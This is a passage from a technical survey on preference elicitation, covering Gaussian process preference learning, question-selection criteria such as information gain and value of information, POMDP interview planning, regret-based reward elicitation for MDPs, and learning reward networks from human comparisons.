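Multiplying the Φ factors treats errors as independent across answers, although someone who misreads a question once may misread it the same way again. The model also assumes that preferences don't change during the questioning. According to Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, comparisons are typically more consistent over time than numerical ratings, which can shift with a person's mood. That is a reason to ask for comparisons, but a person who has never thought about tolls may still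 form a view while answering.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose options A and B have independent standard normal utilities u(A) and u(B), and σ² = 1/2, so the chance that the person prefers A is Φ(u(A) − u(B)). The person picks A.

The gap u(A) − u(B) starts with mean 0 and variance 2. The person picked A because the gap plus a standard normal error was positive. That total has variance 3, and its mean, given that it is positive, is √3 × 0.80 = 1.38. Two-thirds of its variance comes from the gap and one-third from the error, so the expected gap is two-thirds of 1.38, or 0.92. The answer gives no information about the sum of the two utilities, so the expected sum stays at 0. The expected utilities are therefore +0.46 for A and −0.46 for B.

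Suppose the learner has not asked about option C, whose utility has a correlation of 0.8 with A's and 0 with B's. C's expected utility rises to 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.37. The model now gives a 73% chance that the person would pick A over B if asked again, and a 70% chance that they would pick C over B.

The update also assumes that the errors in different answers are independent. If the learner repeats the question and the person picks A again, the expected gap grows from 0.92 to 1.26. This increase is right if the second answer came with a fresh error, but if the person remembered the first answer, the learner has counted the same evidence twice.

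With a single comparison, these averages can be worked out by hand. In general they can't, because the updated distribution isn't normal. Each factor of Φ makes the bell curve lopsided by shrinking one side more than the other. Chu and Ghahramani use the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the true distribution with a normal one that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The peak is easy to find because there is only one. In the example it is at a gap of 0.77, so the approximation is slightly cautious, putting A at +0.38 instead of +0.46 and the chance of a repeat answer at 70% instead of 73%.

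More accurate methods exist. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the exact result is a *skew* Gaussian process, and that a learner can sample from it efficiently.

Chu and Ghahramani tested their model on five datasets in which each item already had a numerical score, and used the scores to determine which item in a pair was "preferred". On three of the five, their method made significantly fewer errors than one based on support vector machines, a standard classification technique. On a dataset about computer processors, for example, it got 12.1% of test pairs wrong, compared with 15.3% for the other method. No people were asked for their preferences, and the learner did not choose which pairs it was given. They suggested choosing pairs by expected information gain as future work.

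### Choosing the question

The *information gain* of a question is the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy of the distribution over utility functions. Computing this directly is awkward, since it means working out a new distribution over whole functions for every possible answer. Bayes' rule offers a way round. Write u for the utility function and q for the answer. Since p(u | q) / p(u) = p(q | u) / p(q), the average logarithm of either ratio is the same:

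I(u; q) = E[log₂ (p(u | q) / p(u))] = E[log₂ (p(q | u) / p(q))] = H(q) − E[H(q | u)].

H(q) is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer, in bits. E[H(q | u)] is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the utility function exactly, so it measures the noise in the person's own answers. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give without hesitating.

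Both terms concern a single answer with two possible values, so estimating them takes little compute. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) draw many samples of the person's preferences from the current distribution. They average the answer probabilities across the samples to get H(q), and average the entropies to get the noise term.

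At the start of the worked example, each answer to "A or B?" is equally likely, so H(q) is 1 bit. Noise in the person's answers accounts for 0.59 bits on average, which leaves a gain of 0.41 bits. Comparing A with C would gain only about a third as much, because their utilities are probably close and the answer would mostly be noise.

An older criterion, *volume removal*, scores a question by how much weight the answer should remove from the candidate utility functions. The learner multiplies the weight of each candidate by the probability of the observed answer under that candidate. If p is the overall probability of the first answer, a share p of the total weight survives that answer and a share 1 − p survives the other one. The expected removal is then

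p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is highest, at one half, when p = 0.5.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical options always reaches the maximum volume-removal score. The person can only pick at random, so either answer halves the weight of every candidate, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 returns them to their previous values. In the worked example, after the first answer, asking "A or B?" again has p = 0.73 and scores 0.39 on volume removal, while "A or A?" scores 0.5. The information gain is 0.25 bits for the repeated question and 0 for the identical pair, because all the uncertainty about the answer to "A or A?" comes from the person's noise.

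Volume removal had still worked reasonably well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best question usually got stuck on a more useful question before it reached the useless one. Even so, volume removal tended to produce hard questions. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal halves the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, two speeds that nobody can tell apart.

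They compared the two criteria with 15 people in two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each criterion in a random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to those questions. The reward in this study was a weighted sum of features, not a Gaussian process, but the argument about identical options applies to both.

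The same study gives a rule for step 4 of the loop. Each question's score is its information gain minus a penalty for the time it takes, and the system stops asking when even the best question has a negative score. Looking further ahead wouldn't help, because information has diminishing returns, so if no single question is worth the time now, no series of questions is either. To set the penalty, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

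Information gain also counts every part of the utility function as equally worth knowing, including parts that don't affect the decision. Researchers who only want the best option often use *expected improvement* instead, which is the average amount by which a new option would beat the current favourite, counting a loss as zero. After the first answer in the example, C has an expected improvement over A of about 0.33, and a new option unrelated to anything so far has about 0.21. Expected improvement therefore favours showing C next. Information gain would favour comparing A with the unrelated option, which yields roughly 0.37 bits against 0.14 for comparing A with C. (*Value of information* goes a step further and scores a question by how much the answer should improve the final recommendation.)

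### Teaching a robot to play golf

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) combined information gain with a Gaussian process. Ten people taught a robot arm a variant of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were and controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. It showed each person pairs of shots and asked which they preferred.

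The researchers compared three ways of learning, with 15 questions each, and tested them on 5 more random questions per person. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

| Reward model and questions | Test answers predicted | Average rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen by information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
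| Gaussian process, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen by information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The two Gaussian process rows differ only in how the learner picked its questions, so the gap is a fair measure of what good questions add. The comparison with the weighted sum is less general because the task suited the Gaussian process very well. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme of both, so it could never favour a shot at a target in the middle. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, although the Gaussian process caught up. The prediction figures also rest on only 50 test answers per method. The ratings seem more informative to me than the predictions, since the aim was a good shot.

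### Borrowing from earlier users

Fifteen questions is still a lot to ask someone choosing lunch. Bonilla, Guo and Sanner, in *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, reduce the number a new user needs to answer by using earlier users' answers. Their kernel multiplies the similarity of two users by the similarity of two items. Suppose a second person's tastes correlate at 0.5 with those of the person in the worked example. The first person's choice of A over B then raises the second person's expected utility for C by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.18, before the second person has answered anything.

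They tested this on a survey in which 5,000 people in Japan had ranked ten types of sushi. Each user's features included age, gender and region, which matters because food preferences vary a good deal across Japan. The learner trained on a small sample of comparisons from 50 users, then questioned each new user and recommended a type of sushi. Averaged over all 5,000 users, its recommendations lost less utility than those of two methods that started from scratch with each user, even after only a few questions.

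The advantage depended on fitting the kernel to the earlier users' answers. With default settings, the same method did significantly worse. The test also covered only ten types of sushi, which make 45 possible pairs.

### Comparing, ranking and sorting

A learner can also ask for more than one comparison at a time. Zintgraf and colleagues tested several question formats for choosing among options that trade off multiple objectives. In the pairwise format, the person compares the current favourite with one new option. In the ranking format, they insert the new option into an ordered list of all the options so far. In the clustering format, they name a single best option and sort the rest into groups. The learner converts the answers into comparisons and uses them to update a Gaussian process in the usual way.

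With simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally performed best at finding good options and pairwise comparison performed worst, particularly when the answers were noisy. A ranking also shows how the losing options compare with each other, which helps the learner estimate the whole utility function better and so choose what to show next.

The advantage mostly disappeared with real people. Fifty online participants read a description of what to want, then had one minute per format to choose among job offers. They answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions, and all the formats reached similar utility. The simulations had compared formats by number of questions, which favoured ranking because placing an option in a list takes longer than picking one of two. Participants still liked ranking best, although they more often felt that the pairwise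 version captured their preferences.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the system to choose settings for the traffic lights in a busy area. There were 75 candidate settings and 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. The experts stopped after 22 and 20 pairwise questions, and after 8 and 12 ranking questions. Both preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different settings with pairwise questions. Nobody knew the experts' true utilities, and two people with different priorities ought to disagree, so this result doesn't show that ranking is more reliable.

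Ozaki and colleagues add a question about a single outcome, asking the person which objective they would most like to see improved. The learner treats the answer as evidence about the slope of the utility function, namely that a small improvement in that objective should raise utility more than the same improvement in any other.

### Searching for the best design

Some options, such as new car bodies, don't exist until someone builds or simulates them. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) named the search for the best option using only comparisons between two options, which it calls duels. A Gaussian process suits this search because its uncertainty shows where an untried design might be better than the current favourite.

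When each design has several measurable objectives, the learner's estimate of the person's utility may lead it to a design that is worse on every objective than a nearby one. Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, address this with a local search. Their method asks the person to compare two predicted outcomes, evaluates the design with the highest expected improvement, and then moves from it in small steps that should improve all the objectives together. It assumes that people always prefer an outcome that is at least as good on every objective and better on one.

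On six benchmark problems, including vehicle safety and ship design, the method consistently came closer than its rivals to the designs that can't be improved on every objective at once, and it had lower regret. Measuring regret requires knowing the true utility function, so the experiments tested how well the search works when the answers come from a known formula, not whether engineers would answer that way.

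### Where the method strains

Gaussian processes work poorly when options have many features. If each feature independently follows a standard normal distribution, the average squared distance between two random options is twice the number of features. At that distance, with κ = 1, the correlation is 0.14 for two features and about two in a billion for twenty. With twenty features, an answer about one option therefore gives practically no information about the others. Lowering κ raises the correlations, but it also assumes a smoother utility function, which loses some of the flexibility that was the reason for using a Gaussian process.

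In the golf study, Bıyık and colleagues assume a few features and concede that someone still has to design them. A robot's full sequence of movements has far too many dimensions to use directly. Neural networks can learn features from raw data, but they have many more parameters to fit.

A poor kernel can mislead the learner even with few features. If the kernel wrongly gives A and C a correlation of 0.8, it raises C's expected utility by 0.37 without justification, and the learner may recommend C without ever asking about it. A new user's first few answers are too few to correct this reliably. Bonilla and colleagues keep the kernel fixed during questioning because refitting it after each answer would take too long.

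The usual kernel also leaves out common knowledge, such as the fact that a lower toll is better than a higher one, all else being equal. Zintgraf and colleagues tried two ways of adding it. The first was to start from a utility function that rises linearly with each objective instead of from zero. This helped a great deal in the first few questions but eventually did worse than starting from zero if kept, so they removed it after five questions. The second was to add imaginary comparisons in which every option beats the worst conceivable outcome and loses to the best. These did no harm later on, presumably because they are true for anyone who wants more of each objective.

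The computing time for Chu and Ghahramani's method grows with the cube of the number of distinct options compared, so doubling that number multiplies the time by about eight. Extra comparisons among the same options add little time, but if a learner shows two new options in each question, the computing time grows with every question. The learner also has to search for the next question, and a catalogue of 1,000 options contains 499,500 possible pairs.

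Some sets of answers fit no utility function. A person may pick A over B, B over C and C over A, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair. The standard model treats at least one of these answers as an error. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) drops the assumption that every option has a utility and models the preference between each pair directly, so it can represent such cycles. But Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that methods that predict the outcome of each pair without a utility function may need a great many answers to learn that preferences are mostly transitive. And if the cycle is real, the learner still has to recommend something, although the person would trade any of the three options for another.

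## Markov decision processes in elicitation: planning the questions and asking about rewards

After each answer in an interview, the interviewer either asks another question or stops and makes a recommendation. The best question to ask now can depend on what they will be able to ask next. An MDP can describe this sequence of decisions, with the interviewer as the decision maker and the interviewee's preferences as the unknown.

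In elicitation, an MDP can also model the task that the system will carry out for the person. A household robot, for example, acts over many steps, so it needs a reward function for its MDP, and it can ask the person about those rewards. Either role can occur without the other. A doctor can plan a long series of questions about a single choice of treatment, and a robot with a long task can choose each question without planning later ones.

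### Questions that could change the decision

The simplest way to plan an interview is to look one question ahead. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, do this with value of information. Without a question, the interviewer would recommend the decision d with the highest expected utility, EU(d). With it, they can wait for the answer and recommend whatever is best given that answer. The *expected value of information* of a question q is the average improvement:

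EVOI(q) = Σ P(answer | q) max EU(d | answer) − max EU(d),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and each maximum over the decisions. If the same decision is best after every answer, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing, however much it reveals about the person.

Information gain can favour such a question. Suppose an assistant picks a commuter's road, and a minute of her time is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 cents. The toll road saves 10 minutes and costs 1 dollar, so she should take it if a minute is worth more than 10 cents to her. Assume that she answers without error. Asking whether a minute is worth more than 50 cents yields 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can yield. But even if she says no, her average value is 25 cents a minute and the toll road is still the better choice, so the answer changes nothing and the question is worth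 nothing. Asking whether a minute is worth more than 10 cents yields only 0.47 bits, but there is a 10% chance that she says no, and the assistant then saves her an average of 50 cents by avoiding the toll road. This question is therefore worth an average of 5 cents a trip.

The right threshold to ask about is 10 cents a minute because the two roads are equally good at that value. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the most valuable threshold is always one at which two decisions are equally good. The interviewer then has only a short list of thresholds to check.

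The researchers tested the method on decisions about prenatal testing. The tests can detect a chromosomal abnormality but can also cause a miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman weighs these outcomes. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. An earlier study had elicited utility functions from 51 pregnant women. The researchers used four-fifths of these functions to estimate a starting distribution and the rest to simulate new patients' answers, then rotated the groups. The system asked standard-gamble questions until the expected loss from stopping fell below a threshold.

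With a loose threshold, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its recommendations lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost at most 0.015 on average. Some individual losses were much larger than the average, and the worst under the loose threshold was 0.28.

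The early questions were also fairly easy. People make the most errors near the probability at which they are indifferent, and a traditional standard gamble closes in on that probability. Here the probability in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, and the distance fell to 0.13 by the third question.

The same contrast between value and information appears in recent work on language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that can respond to an ambiguous request by answering it or asking what the user meant. With one model, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the method based on value of information, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, the value-based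 method asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, because a correction is informative too. A language model played the users, so the study doesn't show how patient real users would be with either approach.

Finding the question with the highest EVOI takes a long time when the question is which of several options the person likes best, because every possible set of options is a possible question. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) shows that the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask, at least when answers are error-free and the system plans only one question ahead. Suppose a shop asks whether a customer prefers camera A or B, and would then recommend C to those who pick A and D to those who pick B. If it offers C and D instead and lets the customer take the better one, the customer does at least as well. So for every question,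 there is a set of recommendations at least as good. Asking about a set is also at least as good as recommending it, because the shop can always recommend whatever the customer picked. With 506 options, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while an approximate search for a good set of recommendations took 0.05 seconds.

### Planning the whole interview

EVOI scores each question as if it were the last. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier planned the whole interview instead, using a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP). This is an MDP in which the decision maker cannot see the current state and has to rely on a probability distribution over the possible states. The elements are:

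- The hidden state is the person's utility function u, which stays the same throughout.
- The actions are questions and final decisions. A final decision ends the interview.
- Each answer gives noisy evidence about u. In a standard gamble, for example, the person may say yes or no by mistake with a small fixed probability.
- A question q has a cost c(q) for the person's time and effort, and a final decision d earns its expected utility.

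Let P be the interviewer's current distribution over utility functions and P′ the distribution after an answer. The value of being in position P is the larger of two quantities:

decide now: max EU(d, P),

ask first: max [−c(q) + γ Σ P(answer | q) V(P′)],

where V(P′) is the value of continuing the interview from P′ in the best possible way. Looking one question ahead amounts to replacing V(P′) with the value of deciding immediately after the answer.

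This replacement can make the interviewer give up too early. Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes. Six form a ring. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes on the ring (each worth about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (each worth about 0.05), but the interviewer doesn't know which two the person likes. Six decisions each give one of two neighbouring outcomes at random, and a seventh gives a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

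Without any questions, the safe decision is best, since each of the others is worth 0.35 on average. If the interviewer asks about outcome 6 and the person likes it, the liked pair is either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1. The decision that gives 5 or 6 is worth 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, for an average of 0.725, which is still below the safe decision's 0.75. If the person dislikes outcome 6, the best risky decision is worth only 0.5. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has an EVOI of zero, and an interviewer who looks only one step ahead asks nothing.

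However, two or three questions are enough to find the pair. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, and ignoring errors and discounting, this plan is worth about 0.90. Choosing questions by information gain would have avoided the problem, since the question about outcome 6 yields 0.92 bits. In the toll example, though, that method makes the assistant incur a penalty for an answer it has no use for.

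Boutilier could not solve the POMDP exactly. Standard solvers needed a finite list of states, but there are infinitely many possible utility functions, and the probability in a standard gamble can also take any value. The distribution over utility functions also becomes more complicated with each answer. Because an answer may be wrong, it splits a uniform distribution into two pieces of different heights instead of cutting one off, so ten answers can leave 1,024 pieces.

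Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, trained before any interviews on randomly generated positions. In a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, training took over three hours, but the system could then choose a question within hundredths of a second. The two sides of the value equation differed by about 2.5% on average, and the error was similar in the example with the ring. The interviews were generally short, but the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which he attributes to the crude approximation.

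Boutilier's method for handling a distribution with several pieces probably also contributed. He computes the value of a question under each piece and takes the weighted average. This average is only an upper limit, although he presents it as exact. The best decision may differ between pieces, and the interviewer doesn't know which piece is right. In the ring example, an interviewer who knew which of the six possible pairs was right could expect about 0.95, whichever pair it was. The average is therefore also about 0.95, less the cost of asking, which makes even a useless question look better than the safe decision.

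Later researchers greatly reduced the computation needed to solve some of these POMDPs. Doshi and Roy (2008), in *The Permutable POMDP*, consider a system that must identify which of several requests a user made. If all requests are equally easy to recognise and all mistakes equally bad, the right type of action depends only on how sure the system is. For example, the system should take the same type of action whether it is 60% sure that the user wants a CD and 40% sure that they want the television, or the reverse. With ten possible requests, the solver can treat up to 3.6 million orderings of the same probabilities as one. These assumptions would not suit prenatal testing, where some mistakes are much worse than others.

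Most current systems still look only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list this as one limitation of their method. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) leaves open whether, when the system can ask only a few questions, planning several steps ahead would beat choosing the question with the highest information gain each time.

### Pricing one kind of question against another

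Boutilier's model gives each question its own cost, so it can also choose between kinds of questions. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies this choice for someone who has to pick the best few of many candidates, such as job applicants, on a limited budget. Evaluators can give one candidate a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or say which of two is better. Ratings can be cheaper and quickly give a rough picture of who is good. Comparisons are better at ordering the strongest candidates, but two candidates chosen at random for comparison may well both have no chance of selection.

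Choosing the evaluation with the highest ratio of EVOI to cost can fail when answers are yes or no, because one such answer can shift the estimates only by a limited amount. The same difficulty arises in Boutilier's ring. If no single answer could change the current selection, every ratio is zero and the rule cannot rank the evaluations, even though the selection may be far from certain.

Goldberger and Rudi therefore start with a different way of scoring evaluations. They set a cutoff between the selected candidates and the rest, then add up the expected amounts by which selected candidates fall below it and rejected ones rise above it. They choose the evaluation expected to reduce this total most per unit of cost. Once the budget is nearly gone, there are few later questions to prepare for, so they switch back to EVOI.

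They also had to correct their score, which at first overvalued ratings because it rewarded any reduction in uncertainty. Unlike comparisons, ratings reveal how good the candidates are on average. Learning that everyone is better than expected reduces uncertainty about each candidate but doesn't help to choose between them.

Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, describe a system that searches for the best design by either running an experiment or asking an expert which of two designs would do better. It always takes the action with the highest EVOI per unit of cost. The table gives their results on how the mix of experiments and questions changes with cost, for a standard test problem with six design variables and simulated expert answers.

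| Cost of an experiment, in comparisons | Share of budget spent on comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 41% |

The timing matters as well as the total. When an experiment used as much of the budget as five comparisons, the system spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons and only 4% of the last quarter. Early comparisons rule out bad designs while using little of the budget, but the best designds are so close that only a measurement can tell them apart. The expert here is predicting how designs will perform, not revealing a personal preference, but the same pricing rule applies to questions about preferences.

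A common cost scale lets us compare different actions only if their benefits are also in the same units. *QUIVER* (2026) also divides expected benefit by cost, but it measures the benefit of preference questions in information gain and the benefit of evaluating a design in expected utility. Multiplying every utility by ten would multiply the benefit-to-cost ratio of evaluations by ten without changing the ratio for questions, so the balance between them depends on how the designer scales utility.

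### Asking about the rewards of an MDP

In the second role, the MDP describes the task a system will carry out, and the system learns the rewards from the person's answers. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) assumes that the system knows the transition probabilities but has only upper and lower bounds on each reward r(s, a). As with feature counts, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each reward's weight is the expected number of times the policy collects it, with later times discounted.

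The system has no probabilities for the rewards, only the set R of reward functions that fit the bounds, so it can't compute an expected utility and considers the worst case instead. A policy's regret under a reward function is how much worse it does than the best policy for that function. Its *maximum regret* is the largest regret it has under any reward function in R, and the *minimax-regret policy* is the one whose maximum regret is smallest. If its maximum regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ, whichever reward function in R is the true one.

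Suppose an assistant has to choose between a park path, with a total reward between 0 and 10, and a main road, with a reward between 4 and 6. Choosing the path could lose 6, if the path is worth 0 and the road 6. Choosing the road could also lose 6, if the path is worth 10 and the road 4. Tossing a coin loses at most 3 on average, so it is the minimax-regret policy. Under *maximin*, a more common cautious rule, the assistant would choose the option with the best guaranteed reward. It would always take the road, which is worth at least 4, even though the person might greatly prefer the path.

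The system learns more by asking *bound queries*, which have the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?". Here it might ask whether the path is worth at least 5. If the person says yes, always taking the path loses at most 1. If they say no, always taking the road loses at most 1. A designer who tolerates a regret of 1 can stop after this single question, although the path's reward could still be anywhere in a range of 5 points. The full procedure is a loop:

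1. Compute the minimax-regret policy for the current bounds.
2. If its maximum regret is small enough, stop and use it.
3. Otherwise choose a reward and ask whether it lies above the midpoint of its bounds.
4. Tighten the bound according to the answer and go back to step 1.

To choose the reward in step 3, the system multiplies the gap between each reward's bounds by how often the minimax-regret policy collects that reward. It does the same for the rival policy that causes the largest regret, then asks about the reward with the highest product. A simpler rule asks about the reward with the widest gap.

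Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards per MDP. With the first rule, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed the remaining questions to prove it. At the end, the gaps between the bounds on the rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original total. The simpler rule revealed more about the reward function, cutting the total to 15.6% of the original, but reduced regret more slowly.

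The difference was larger in a more structured task, dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. This MDP had 900 state–action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the system asked about only 12% of the pairs. It didn't need tighter bounds on the rest, either because good policies rarely reach those pairs or because no reward within the bounds would change the best policy.

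Computing minimax regret exactly is slow, so for the servers Regan and Boutilier used a faster approximation. In small tests its error averaged well under 10%, but it can underestimate the regret, and a stopping rule that relies on an underestimate loses its guarantee. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) corrects this problem. Its method compares the chosen policy with a limited set of rival policies and computes how much the missing rivals could add to the regret. The system stops only when the computed regret plus this possible error is small enough. While the person thinks about a question, the system removes rivals ruled out by the latest answers and adds more relevant ones.

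They tested this on a simulated system that helps people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. Twelve numbers determined the rewards. The upper limit on regret fell to 20% of its starting value after about 12 questions, and the system found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed set of rivals, it needed almost 35 questions to reach the 20% level and never found an optimal policy. A caregiver answers the questions in this design, so the policy would reflect the caregiver's view of how much intrusion is acceptable, which may differ from that of the person being helped.

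In all these experiments, a program answered from a known reward function and never made a mistake. The guarantee depends on error-free answers. If someone wrongly says that the park path is worth at least 5, the system permanently rules out the true reward function, and the regret it reports no longer limits how much the person can lose. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work.

### What the person has to judge

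To answer a bound query, a person must weigh a reward against a number. The system can avoid this by using a standard gamble on the best and worst steps. The person then only has to compare, but must still judge a single step separately from everything that follows it. For example, a caregiver may think well of a loud prompt because it gets the task finished. The model already includes the reward for finishing separately, so if the caregiver's answer about the prompt also reflects it, the system counts it twice. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this confusion between immediate reward and long-term value but do not address it.

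Interactive value iteration, which Weng and Zanuttini proposed in 2013, asks only for comparisons. The system starts with the order of the possible rewards, r₁ < r₂ < r₃ and so on, but not their sizes. It runs the usual planning calculation and tracks the expected amount of each reward from every action. If the known information doesn't determine which of two actions is better, the system asks the person to compare the bundles of rewards expected from each. For example, it may ask whether r₁ and r₃ together are at least as good as two of r₂. Each answer gives a linear inequality in the reward values, which may settle later comparisons without another question.

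*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes three improvements. The system waits until it has calculated the bundles for all the actions before asking anything, asks first the questions whose answers should settle the most, and allows small errors in the early rounds. Together these changes cut the average number of questions from 189 to 66 for a server task of the same size as Regan and Boutilier's, and from 170 to 71 for the dementia task. These totals cannot be compared directly with the 200 and 60 bound queries, because the comparison method begins with the rewards already in order and the researchers generated their own random rewards.

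The bundles can also be harder to judge than the example suggests. Their contents are discounted averages, so a real question might ask someone to compare 2.3 of one reward and 0.4 of another with 1.7 of a third. Regan and Boutilier suggest having people compare whole trajectories, or summaries that count only the events that earn a reward. The caregiver could then watch two ways of getting through the hand-washing and say which went better, without separating the prompt from its results. The learner would then have to infer which steps were good from a single answer about the whole sequence.

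## Learned networks that learn from answers and ask questions

A Gaussian process can learn from comparisons of whole trajectories if a few features describe each trajectory. For video or text, researchers usually use a neural network, which learns its own features. The network takes a state and an action and outputs an estimated reward r̂(s, a).

### Fitting a network to comparisons

The network adds up its estimated rewards over each fragment. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the gap between the totals for A and B into the chance that the person prefers A. There is no β here, because the network can scale all its rewards up or down instead. Training adjusts the network to lower the *Bradley–Terry loss*,

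loss = −Σ log P(chosen over rejected),

where the sum runs over all the answers so far. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1, so the network gives A a 73% chance. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31. If they pick B, it is 1.31. The push on the gap between the totals equals the probability that the network gave to the option the person rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising answers therefore change the network most.

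Every step in a fragment gets the same push, so it takes many answers to learn which step mattered. If a loud prompt appears mostly in the hand-washing sessions that the caregiver prefers, its estimated reward rises. If it appears equally often in preferred and rejected sessions, the pushes roughly cancel.

Unlike the Gaussian process, the network does not estimate its own uncertainty. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points, often with a different resample of the answers for each. Suppose three networks predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that the person prefers A to B. The average is 50%, but the spread shows that the learner is uncertain about the person's preference. If all three predict 50% for another pair, the ensemble consistently predicts that the person is indifferent, and the answer would be mostly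 noise. A learner that asks about the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble will choose the first pair. A pair of identical options has zero variance, just as it has zero information gain. But networks trained in the same way can share a mistake, so low variance does not always mean that their predictions are accurate.

### Robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put these parts together in a system that runs three processes at once:

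1. A policy acts in the environment and learns by trial and error to get more of the estimated reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and shows them to a person. The person picks one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them.
3. An ensemble of three reward networks trains on all the answers so far.

The system considered about ten pairs for every one it showed, and chose those on which the three networks disagreed most. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of an error falls toward zero as the gap in reward grows, but people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious choices.

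The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Every task had a true reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to score it. On the robotics tasks, learning from 700 comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were half to fully as efficient as error-free simulated ones, depending on the task. On one task they did better than the simulated answers, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

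The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the system outscored the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, it never got past the first level. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The team also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. No reward function for this existed, and nobody could have demonstrated it with such a body, so IRL would have had no demonstrations to learn from. However, each comparison provides little information. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) points out that a demonstration shows an action at every time step, while a comparison gives a single judgement about two whole trajectories, so he chooses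 comparisons carefully.

Christiano and colleagues used simulated answers to compare choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random, and found that choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They call the method "a crude approximation" and would rather have chosen pairs by the expected value of information.

The timing of the questions mattered much more than the choice of pairs to compare. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward networks learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. So the system had to keep asking about new behaviour as the policy changed, but picking the best pair was of doubtful value.

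Asking fewer questions would also have saved little money. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 Atari comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with 25 dollars for computing.

### What language models kept and what they dropped

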